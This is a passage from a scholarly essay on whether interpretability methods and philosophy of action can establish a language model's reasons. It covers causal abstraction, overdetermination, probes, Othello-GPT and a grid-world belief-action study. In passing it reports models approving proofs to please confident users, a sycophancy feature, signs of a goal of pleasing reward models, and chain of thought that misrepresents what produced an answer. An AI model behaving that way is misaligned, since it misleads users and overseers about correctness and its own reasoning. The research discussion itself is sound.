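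They searched for explanations in two directions. First, they listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly and, for each, an average of about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

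Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but training on more than four gates didn't reduce them further. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively in this way, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

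These counts exaggerate the problem for anyone who wants to know a model's reasons. A circuit that can compute XOR in isolation may not be what produced the output in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference might matter to an engineer, but if two accounts place the model's assessment of a proof in different groups of neurons, then on both accounts the model approved the proof because it registered that the proof was valid. And because XOR depends on both inputs, every correct account of the network has to include both.

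### An algorithm can match almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If a network and an algorithm give the same outputs, some translation between them makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, provided there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. The proof assumes that every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations at each layer, that for every possible output each layer has some pattern that can produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.

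Roughly, the first assumption means that a translation can recover the input from the activations and look up the value that any variable in the algorithm would have for that input. The second means that after an intervention there is always some pattern of activations that yields the output the algorithm requires. The match with the algorithm is perfect, but only because the translation contains the answers, much like the table of stored conversations in Block's machine.

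Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice by training them. They gave small open language models called Pythia a text about two people, Juana and Kristi, that ended with Kristi giving something to someone. The models had to supply "Juana". The researchers tried to match the models to an algorithm with one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came up again in the same order or the reverse. With a flexible, non-linear translation, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm perfectly. One larger model began to solve the task only about 3,000 steps into its training, but the most flexible translation gave a nearly perfect match from the start.

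The theorem also covers the two procedures for approving proofs, since they give the same reply to every message. With an unrestricted translation, a researcher could map either procedure onto the model, and so report either validity or confidence as the model's reason.

### Ruling out contrived translations

An obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, and most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations of the activation space. They usually argue that later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction, so a linear translation is more likely to find something the network uses. In the Pythia experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and they followed the model's actual ability much more closely than flexible translations did.

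But networks may not represent everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents non-linearly, but they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively appealing but admit that they can't formally justify the intuition. The restriction to linear representations is a reasonable bet about how networks work, but a researcher who relies on it could miss a consideration that the network represents non-linearly.

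Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by their predictions. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation between the two exists, however contrived, but deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces because she judges whether each pair matches, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, that explanation is wrong, or at least too general.

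Contrived translations can fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation to sentences with one set of names, the match was poor on sentences with different names. Their translations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't demanding enough.

The two procedures for approving proofs predict the same replies to new messages, but a researcher can distinguish them by testing what they predict about interventions on those messages. She might fit her translation to number theory proofs from users who say they are certain, then swap the corresponding states while the model reads geometry proofs from users who say they have checked everything three times. If the swaps still have the effects that one procedure predicts, her translation is more than a table of the examples she fitted it to.

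### Average effects and single replies

Choosing a good translation does not settle how strong a causal claim the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a ladder of three rungs, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to sort such claims. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

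1. **Association.** Activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal.
2. **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses across a set of prompts. This supports a claim about the effect of that change on those prompts, but not the claim that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to trick the model.
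3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt, the model complied, but it would have refused if a certain activation had been different.

Evidence on one rung doesn't establish a claim on the next. The claim that the model approved *this* proof because it was valid belongs on the third rung. Removing a validity state might sharply lower the approval rate across a thousand proofs but make no difference to this one.

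Joshi and colleagues think that claims on the third rung are still largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic about individual activations, because a researcher can rerun the same message with one activation changed. Their view is more plausible for claims about considerations, such as what the model would have replied had it not registered that the proof was valid. To test such a claim, the researcher has to decide which activations to change and which to hold fixed. That decision depends on her translation of activations into considerations, so the counterfactual can be no more reliable than the translation.

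In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. They judged that readers could take about half of the claims to be on a higher rung of the causal ladder than the evidence supports. They classified the claims partly by verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than bad experiments, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong. But a paper's statement that a state "drives" a reply is not yet evidence that the state was the reason for it.

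They also separate three easily confused claims about a component: that it is enough to change the output, that the output would have been different without it, and that no other pathway could have produced the same output. In their view, patching supports only the first. The difference between the first and the second is especially important when a model has two good reasons for the same reply.

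### When either consideration would have been enough

An effect is overdetermined when each of two factors would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a model approves a proof if the proof is valid or the user is confident, and a confident user sends it a valid proof. A researcher removes the model's validity state, and the model still approves. She restores it and removes the confidence state, and the model still approves. If she tested only one factor at a time, she might conclude that neither affected the reply. She has to remove both at once. If the model then objects, at least one of them contributed to the approval.

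Scores can sometimes show that a state contributed even when removing it doesn't change the reply. Suppose that without either state, the score for "correct" would be 1 below the score for "incorrect", and that each state adds 2 to the score for "correct". With both states, "correct" scores 3 above "incorrect", which gives it a probability of about 95% if we count only those two words. Removing either state reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to about 73%. The verdict would usually be the same, but the drop in probability would show that the state had contributed.

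Backup components in a network can mask even this drop, because they do little until researchers disable another component and then take over its function. Joshi and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Wang and colleagues and by McGrath and colleagues, to support the point that another pathway may be just as sufficient as the one a researcher has found. If the confidence state takes over whenever the validity state is missing, removing the validity state might hardly change the scores, even if that state had produced the whole effect in the original run.

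Joint removal doesn't show which of the two was at work either. To find out, the researcher has to prevent the back-up from stepping in. She can remove the validity state while holding everything through which confidence affects the answer at its values from the original run. Then she can do the reverse. In an ideal case, the results would look like this:

| What happened in the original run | Remove either state alone | Remove both | Remove validity, hold confidence's influence fixed | Remove confidence, hold validity's influence fixed |
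|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity produced the approval, confidence was a back-up | approves | objects | objects | approves |
| Confidence produced the approval, validity was a back-up | approves | objects | approves | objects |
| Both contributed, and either was enough | approves | objects | approves | approves |

The first two rows correspond to the two procedures at the start of this section. The procedures give the same replies to every message and react identically to the simpler removals, but they behave differently when the back-up can't respond. In the first row, validity was the model's reason, if it has reasons, even though the outcome would have been the same without it, as with Mary's asparagus. In the third row, the answer to Davidson's challenge is that the model acted on both considerations.

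Real results would be harder to interpret. A back-up might be partly active all along, and the two influences might pass through the same components, so a researcher couldn't hold one fixed without affecting the other. Overdetermination therefore makes it harder in practice to find the reason a model acted on, but it doesn't imply that there is no such reason.

### Different accounts that give the same reason

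Researchers who have all the experimental results can still disagree about what counts as the correct account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network has a unique underlying explanation, which consists of the computations it has learned to perform. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so predicting the right outputs isn't enough. By this standard, the two procedures for approving proofs can't both be fully faithful accounts of the same model.

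Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single true decomposition into parts. They point out that a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and that neither is the only properly mechanistic level. Similarly, interpretability researchers may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the settings they choose. A feature for valid proofs, for example, might split into one for proofs in which every step follows and another for proofs that leave out no case.

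These views conflict less than they seem to when the question is about reasons, because several levels of description can be correct without giving rival answers about the reason. The broad feature and the two narrow ones could both belong to accurate descriptions of the same run. They would give the same reason at different levels of detail, since a proof is valid if every step follows and no case is missing. Williams and colleagues say that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose. If they want to know whether the model acted on validity or confidence, a decomposition that combines the two in one feature is a bad one, even if it predicts replies well.

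Two networks can have the same reason for an output even if they run different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' internal representations. Their score is close to 1 when the representations don't reveal whether two networks use the same procedure or different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

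They obtained a similar result with the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that Pythia and GPT-2 models use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. So researchers can sometimes tell whether two models implement the same algorithm differently or use different algorithms, without first having to describe those algorithms. However, the method compares representations by linear transformations, so it relies on the common assumption that networks represent things linearly.

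Whichever of the six procedures one of these networks used, it would accept a list because the list contained each number exactly once. Two mathematicians can likewise check a proof by different methods and both approve it because it is valid. A low score between two models would show that they work differently, but not that they respond to different considerations.

Having several circuit descriptions of the same output is therefore less of a problem for attributing reasons than their number suggests. Two descriptions can be compatible with the same reason even if they place a consideration in different neurons, describe it at different levels or give different methods for detecting it. The attribution is in doubt when they identify different considerations as the cause, such as when one traces a reply to the validity of a proof and the other traces it to the user's confidence. Researchers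 have a good chance of settling that dispute, because they can vary the proof and the user's tone independently and then intervene on the states that respond to each.

A dispute over what a single state represents would be harder to settle. One researcher might label the state "the proof is valid" and another "an expert would approve of this proof". Experts usually approve valid proofs, so both labels would lead to the same predictions in almost every experiment. Nelson's motive for going on deck may be impossible to discover because the evidence is lost. The researchers, however, could have a record of every activation and agree about what each one caused, but still need a way to decide what the state represents.

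## When does an internal cause count as a belief or a goal?

Suppose researchers agree that a particular state raised a model's score for "correct". That state is part of the model's reason only if it represents something, such as that the proof is valid, and what it represents affected the reply. An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows why the second condition matters. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, and the words she sings have a meaning, but the meaning plays no part in breaking the glass, because nonsense at the same pitch would have broken it too. Similarly, an activation could carry the information that a proof is valid but affect the reply for an unrelated reason.

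### Does what a state represents do any work?

Davidson's view of the mind raises this problem for human reasons. In "Mental Events" (1970), he defended three claims: mental events cause physical events, as when a decision makes an arm go up; whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them; and no strict law connects events described in mental terms with anything else. The law that covers the decision and the movement must therefore describe both in physical terms, so the decision is also a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism.

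Critics objected that, on this view, a decision's physical properties do all the work. Jaegwon Kim turned the objection into what philosophers call the exclusion argument:

1. Any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. Mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
3. Mental and physical properties don't routinely produce the same effect twice over.
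4. So mental properties make no contribution of their own to physical events.

The counterpart of premise 1 is plainly true of a language model. The weights and the activations in one layer determine the activations in the next by arithmetic that makes no reference to validity or users.

Davidson replied, in line with his answer to Melden, that it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties did the causing. But even if we agree that the soprano's singing broke the glass, we can still ask whether the pitch or the meaning of her singing mattered.

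Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a more useful reply with their idea of a program explanation. Suppose a sealed flask cracks as the water in it boils, because a particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. The water's temperature also explains the crack, because it made it almost certain that some molecule or other would break the glass, even though the temperature itself exerts no force. In the same way, a model's registering that a proof is valid might ensure that some pattern of activation or other raises the score of "correct".

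To support a program explanation, a researcher would need many activation patterns with the same content. She could get them by giving the model the same proof in French or in different notation, as well as other valid proofs. If all the resulting states raise the score of "correct", validity is a good explanation. If only the states produced by elegant English proofs raise it, style is probably the explanation.

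Interventionists, who define causes by what would happen if something changed, reply to Kim differently. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one, so its being red better explains why she pecked. List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea against the exclusion argument. An action often doesn't depend on the exact physical state of the brain, because a slightly different state with the same content would have led to the same action.

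On this account, the researcher has to show that changing what the state represents changes the output in the appropriate way, and that changing the state's numerical values without changing what it represents does not change the output. The Jacobian lens experiments on Claude partly showed the first of these. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to ones that suited China, although swaps of this kind often failed.

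Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires everything else to stay fixed, but nobody can change what an activation represents while holding all its numbers fixed. Interventionists therefore exempt the numbers that make up the state from this requirement, and some critics think that this assumes what Kim denies. The dispute is unresolved, but it gives no reason to treat people and models differently, because if Kim's exclusion argument works, human beliefs don't contribute to human actions either.

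### Concepts are not yet attitudes

An internal state may affect a model's behavior because of its content and still not be a belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers erased information about whether nouns were singular or plural from a model's activations. The model then became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using the information. But few people would conclude that it had believed anything about the subject of the sentence.

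Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is true, or wanting or intending it to be. Active concepts alone don't show which proposition a model represents. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start it.

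The same goes for a feature labelled "valid proof". The model might believe that the proof is valid, suppose that it is for the sake of argument, aim to make it valid, or believe that the user thinks it is. Only some of these attitudes could be part of a reason for approving the proof.

Chalmers's main proposal is thought logging, in which a second system would record a model's important attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He also suggests "reason logging", which would link one attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. A reliable reason log would meet Davidson's challenge directly. In the example of the user's proof, it would show whether the decision to reply "correct"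 was linked to a judgement about the proof, a judgement about the user, or both.

In 1974 David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly everything about a model's computation. They would still need a theory that matches computational states to particular attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. Chalmers finds two principles in most existing theories. The information principle is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, perhaps during the system's training. The use principle is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Few philosophers think either principle is enough on its own.

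Together they can help with a state that one researcher labels "the proof is valid" and another labels "an expert would approve of this proof". The state goes with both conditions, so information hardly separates the labels. Its uses might. If the state also leads the model to rely on the theorem in a later proof, the first label looks better. If it leads the model to predict what a referee will write, even about a proof the model treats as flawed elsewhere, the second does. (On many theories content also depends on the system's surroundings, in which case no examination of activations alone could settle it.)

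### What the current methods could log

Chalmers assesses four methods by how much they could contribute to such a log. In one of them, causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's activations until it no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore them piece by piece to find which ones bring the answer back. They can then edit the relevant layer so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But the edit is fragile. The edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", which it should do if it now believed that the tower was in Rome. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

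Probes can find whole propositions. Researchers have trained them to detect from a model's activations whether a key is in a chest, and more recent probes can combine a name and a country into the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But to train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. Chalmers doesn't see how to extend the method to goals without independent information about the model's goals.

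Sparse autoencoders turn activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features. Researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, so the method is better suited to an open-ended log, but it mostly logs concepts. It can't have a separate feature for every proposition, and it isn't clear that it distinguishes believing from wanting.

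A feature's label can be misleading. Researchers labelled one feature "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model rather than to anything it represents. If this feature caused the model to approve a proof, it might be like the examiner's tiredness, which affects the marks without being a reason for them.

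Chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals. According to Chalmers, its main weakness is that it often misrepresents or omits what produced the answer.

Some philosophers will object that models have no minds and so no attitudes to log. Chalmers suggests avoiding this dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In that sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This is reasonable for a research programme, but it makes attitudes easy to attribute. Saying that a thermostat turns on the heating "because it is cold and the goal is 70 degrees" has the form of a reason explanation, but it doesn't show that the thermostat acts for reasons as people do.

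### Standards for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a model's belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects where the model does well. It should be coherent, so if the model represents a sentence as true, it should represent the sentence's negation as false. It should be uniform, working in the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output. They treat these standards as matters of degree.

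The standards are demanding because a probe can meet one and fail another. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on simple negations of them, so they hadn't found a general record of what the model took to be true.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes applied to its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

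The probe might have learned the rules and worked out the board itself from activations that recorded only the list of moves. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change a square from black to white, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. They had also left a quarter of the game's possible positions out of the model's training, and it still coped with them, so it is unlikely that it was only repeating what it had memorised.

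Othello-GPT's internal representations of the board do well on accuracy and use, but they can't show the uniformity across domains that Herrmann and Levinstein require, because the model handles only Othello. For larger models, Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence of belief inconclusive. That doesn't rule out attributing particular beliefs in narrow areas. For example, to find out whether a model approved a proof because it believed the proof was valid, a researcher needs the internal state to meet the criteria for proofs, but not for facts about geography.

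### One cause for many answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers tacit knowledge, a weaker kind of state than belief. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, she describes it as a structure that guides a system's behaviour even though nobody can simply read it off like a rule in a program. A system has tacit knowledge of a fact only if the answers that depend on that fact have a common cause inside the system.

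Two networks might both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, even though one has memorised each answer separately and the other uses the same component for all the questions. An intervention distinguishes them. Changing one stored question-answer pair in the first network changes only that answer, while changing the shared component in the second changes all its answers about the tower. The same kind of intervention is a good way to tell whether a model has a general state for valid proofs or just many separate reactions to familiar ones.

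Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions, because they represent the same thing by slightly different patterns in different contexts. For example, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" share no exact pattern for coffee that could engage the same component every time. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if the network processes them the same way, and that language models use similar patterns for inputs with similar meanings.

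Budding's evidence that models have tacit knowledge comes from the same editing experiments that Chalmers discusses. After an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also changed its answers to paraphrased questions and described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This suggests that a group of answers has a common cause. But the failures in the reverse direction suggest that the group is smaller than it would be for a person who knew where the tower was. Davies's account allows for this, since a system may have tacit knowledge relative to one group of questions and not another. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. In a reason explanation, it would supply at most the information on which a model acts.

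### Neurons as reasons for propositions

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a method that measures how strongly a neuron supports a proposition. They mean reasons for belief, as when dark clouds are a reason to think it will rain, although the method's name suggests that it could find a model's reasons directly.

They start with a sample of inputs, such as messages, and record the neuron's activation on each. They treat a proposition as the set of inputs for which it is true. They give each input an initial probability, multiply it by e to the power of the neuron's activation on that input, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

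D = ½ log (new odds of A / initial odds of A).

A neuron's strength is positive if it counts in favour of A and negative if it counts against A. For a group of neurons, the strength is calculated from the sum of their activations on each input.

Here is an invented example with four equally likely messages.

| Message | Activation | e to the power of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, confident user | 2 | 7.39 |
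| Valid proof, neutral user | 1 | 2.72 |
| Flawed proof, confident user | 1 | 2.72 |
| Flawed proof, neutral user | 0 | 1.00 |

The initial odds that the proof is valid are 1 to 1. The new odds are (7.39 + 2.72) / (2.72 + 1.00), or about 2.72, so the neuron supports "the proof is valid" with strength 0.5. It supports "the user is confident" with the same strength. This is a virtue of the method as a description, since single neurons often respond to several things. But it also shows that the strengths can't be used to determine which consideration influenced the model.

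The result also depends on the sample. Suppose a neuron activates at 1 when the user is confident and 0 when the user is neutral, regardless of the proof. If three out of four valid proofs in the sample come from confident users, but only one out of four flawed proofs does, the neuron will support "the proof is valid" with a strength of about 0.24. That support comes entirely from the correlation between confidence and validity in the sample.

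Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore test their interpretations by intervention. They used the strengths to pick 20 neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits, then altered those neurons. For nine of the ten digits, this moved the network away from the right answer every time. Moving it to a particular wrong digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits.

They also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which had to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They changed five neurons that strongly supported the model's answer and five that counted against it. This reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. Similar changes also made the model's own writing about *Titanic* more positive or more negative.

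So the method can find neurons that affect an answer, but the changes were large. To reverse a positive answer, Hornischer and Leitgeb set each supporting neuron's activation to its average minus five times its current value. Equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons would be an important comparison. Hornischer and Leitgeb also made their changes in the model's last layer, where it is hard to distinguish a state that represents a sentence as positive from one that prepares the model to say so.

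Even a perfect version of the method would identify only part of what Davidson called a primary reason, which consists of a belief and a pro attitude, such as a desire or goal. It might show that certain neurons represent the proof as valid, but not what goal, if any, the model had in acting on that information.

### An agent that knows where the wall is

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure a model's beliefs and values together and compare them with its actions. They had gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, move through a nine-by-nine grid shown as text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The study covers 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

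To estimate beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the results into a probability for each possible state of the game. To estimate the values of the states that each move would lead to, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a set of values that would make an agent's observed choices likely.

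They then calculated the belief-action gap,

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move the model made),

where both expectations use the decoded beliefs. In their worked example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.48.

They made these measurements twice, once when they forced the model to choose without reasoning and once after it had reasoned. The table gives their main results. Every row except the one for all decisions covers states that they kept out of the training data for the probes or value models.

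| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location decoded to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Possession of the key decoded correctly | 100% | 89.5% |
| Model's move predicted from the inferred values | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Average gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Average gap, states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |

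After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about where it is more precise.

The gap measures how much value the model's moves lost on average, and the study does not report how often the moves departed from its beliefs. A large gap also need not mean that the model acted against its own beliefs and values, because a sensible move will look like a failure if the inferred values are wrong. Those values predicted fewer than half of the model's moves on new states, when random guessing would get a quarter right. Part of the improvement could also come from the vaguer beliefs. When a belief is spread over squares with different best moves, the expected values of the four moves tend to become more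 similar, which can shrink the gap by itself.

In the three clearest mismatches, the model moved into a wall, yet it correctly reported that the direction was blocked when Okcu and colleagues asked about the same grid. But it answered these questions in separate runs, so it may not have registered the wall when it made the move. They also asked for such reports at many points in the model's reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six reports changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. Corrections in these reports therefore don't explain most of the changes in its preferred move.

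The researchers then intervened, first on the written reasoning, by pairing the grid from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17% to its original move on that grid. Adding one sentence that claimed another move was correct always changed the model's preference when the probability of the original move was below 70%, and still did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

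Interventions on the activations had much less effect. The researchers intervened at a place where the activations predicted how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The model may store its choice elsewhere or in a form that these edits don't reach, so the failures don't show that the activations play no part.

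None of these experiments edited the decoded beliefs themselves. For a reason explanation, the most important test would be to edit them, as researchers did successfully with Othello-GPT. They would change the represented location from one side of a wall to the other and see whether the model moved as it should from the new square. Without that test, the study shows that the information was present and that the moves partly fitted it, but not that the information caused the moves.

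### Plans and intentions

An intention is more than a belief plus a desire. Someone who wants a cake and knows where to buy one may not intend to buy one. On Michael Bratman's influential account, an intention settles what to do. It leads the agent to work out how to do it, and the agent tends not to reconsider it unless something relevant changes.

The philosopher Iwan Williams has examined whether representations in language models have five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He concludes that some are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

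The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles a goal in some ways. The model chose earlier words to lead up to "rabbit", which is close to working out the means to an end. But features for "habit" were active at the same time, so the plan may not have been settled, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep to the plan rather than reconsider it.

The grid experiment provides some evidence on that point. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, and the more strongly the model favoured a move, the harder it was to change that preference by adding a sentence. This looks like a modest version of the stability Bratman describes. According to the added sentence, the model had looked at the grid again and found a better move, and a person who had really done so ought to reconsider too.

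### Do models want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that language models have desires than that they have representations. They hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, both on interpretivism and on the view that attitudes are internal states with the right role. They find the evidence that the models have such dispositions suggestive but not decisive.

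The best evidence comes from agents that write software. They break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that their goal is to meet the user's specification and that they have beliefs about the current state of the code.

Goldstein and Levinstein object that such goals come from the user's prompt, and that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. The first point is a weak objection to a model having a goal on one occasion, since an employee who follows an instruction also has a goal that somebody else chose. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the model has lasting goals of its own, which Shkolnikov requires of an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein's more serious worry is that a model's apparent goals may be a mix of competing tendencies from different stages of training and from the prompt, with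 no clear order of priority.

Models also behave differently when someone changes the wording of a request slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein mention two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour, with the model sometimes saying what it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent support. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody, so that goal doesn't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

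### Why goals are harder to find than beliefs

Among the parts of a reason explanation, the evidence is strongest for states that represent something about the world and affect the output appropriately, such as those representing the squares on an Othello board. There is some evidence for short-term aims, such as ending a line with "rabbit" or repeating a previous choice. The evidence is weakest for the lasting goals that would explain why a model forms one short-term aim and not another. Lindsey and colleagues did find signs of one such goal, pleasing reward models, but they knew beforehand what to look for.

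Goals are harder to find than beliefs, partly because researchers have no correct labels for what a model wants. A researcher can check whether a square is black or a proof is valid, and train a probe on the answers. If she used the instructions in the prompt as labels for goals, the probe would detect what the user asked for, which the model may represent without adopting it as a goal.

In a related study in their appendix, Okcu and colleagues used a grid with four rooms. They trained the same kind of value model on the same activations, first to predict the model's own moves and then to predict the best moves. It correctly predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves and 96.0% of the best moves. The activations therefore contained plenty of information about how to reach the goal square, but that doesn't show how strongly the model was trying to reach it.

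A lasting goal may also be hard to see in activations. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from those that are available but not active, which it would encode in its weights. A person can want a long life without constantly thinking about it. Similarly, a model's tendency to favour truth over agreement might consist in how its weights combine other states, with no feature that activates for "truth".

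The most promising test uses the connection between goals and beliefs. Someone who wants to please will do whatever she believes is pleasing, so changing that belief should change what she does. Suppose a confident user submits a proof that three models know is flawed. The first model aims to assess proofs correctly, the second aims to please the user, and the third has a habit of agreeing with confident people. The first will object to the proof, and the other two will approve it. Now suppose a researcher changes the models' internal representation of what the user wants from praise to finding mistakes. The second model should now object, because it believes that objecting will please the user, while the third should still approve.

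This test would separate a goal from a habit, which suppressing the response to confidence couldn't do. But the researcher must already have found a state that represents what the user wants and shown that the model uses it as a belief. She must also change that state without changing the model's view of the proof. Identifying a goal this way therefore depends on having identified at least one belief, and any mistake about the belief will carry over to the goal.

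## Can a model's own account of its reasons be relied on?

If a language model's explanations of why it called a proof correct were reliable, researchers would have much less need to search its activations for beliefs and goals. We usually learn people's reasons by asking them, and this works well enough that we rarely check the answers. But psychologists have found that people can be confidently wrong about why they did something.

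### The stockings on the right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

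In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports didn't match the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had actually influenced.

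Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their responses by working out a plausible cause, not by observing the real one. People will therefore be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but an outsider who knew the situation could have given the same answer.

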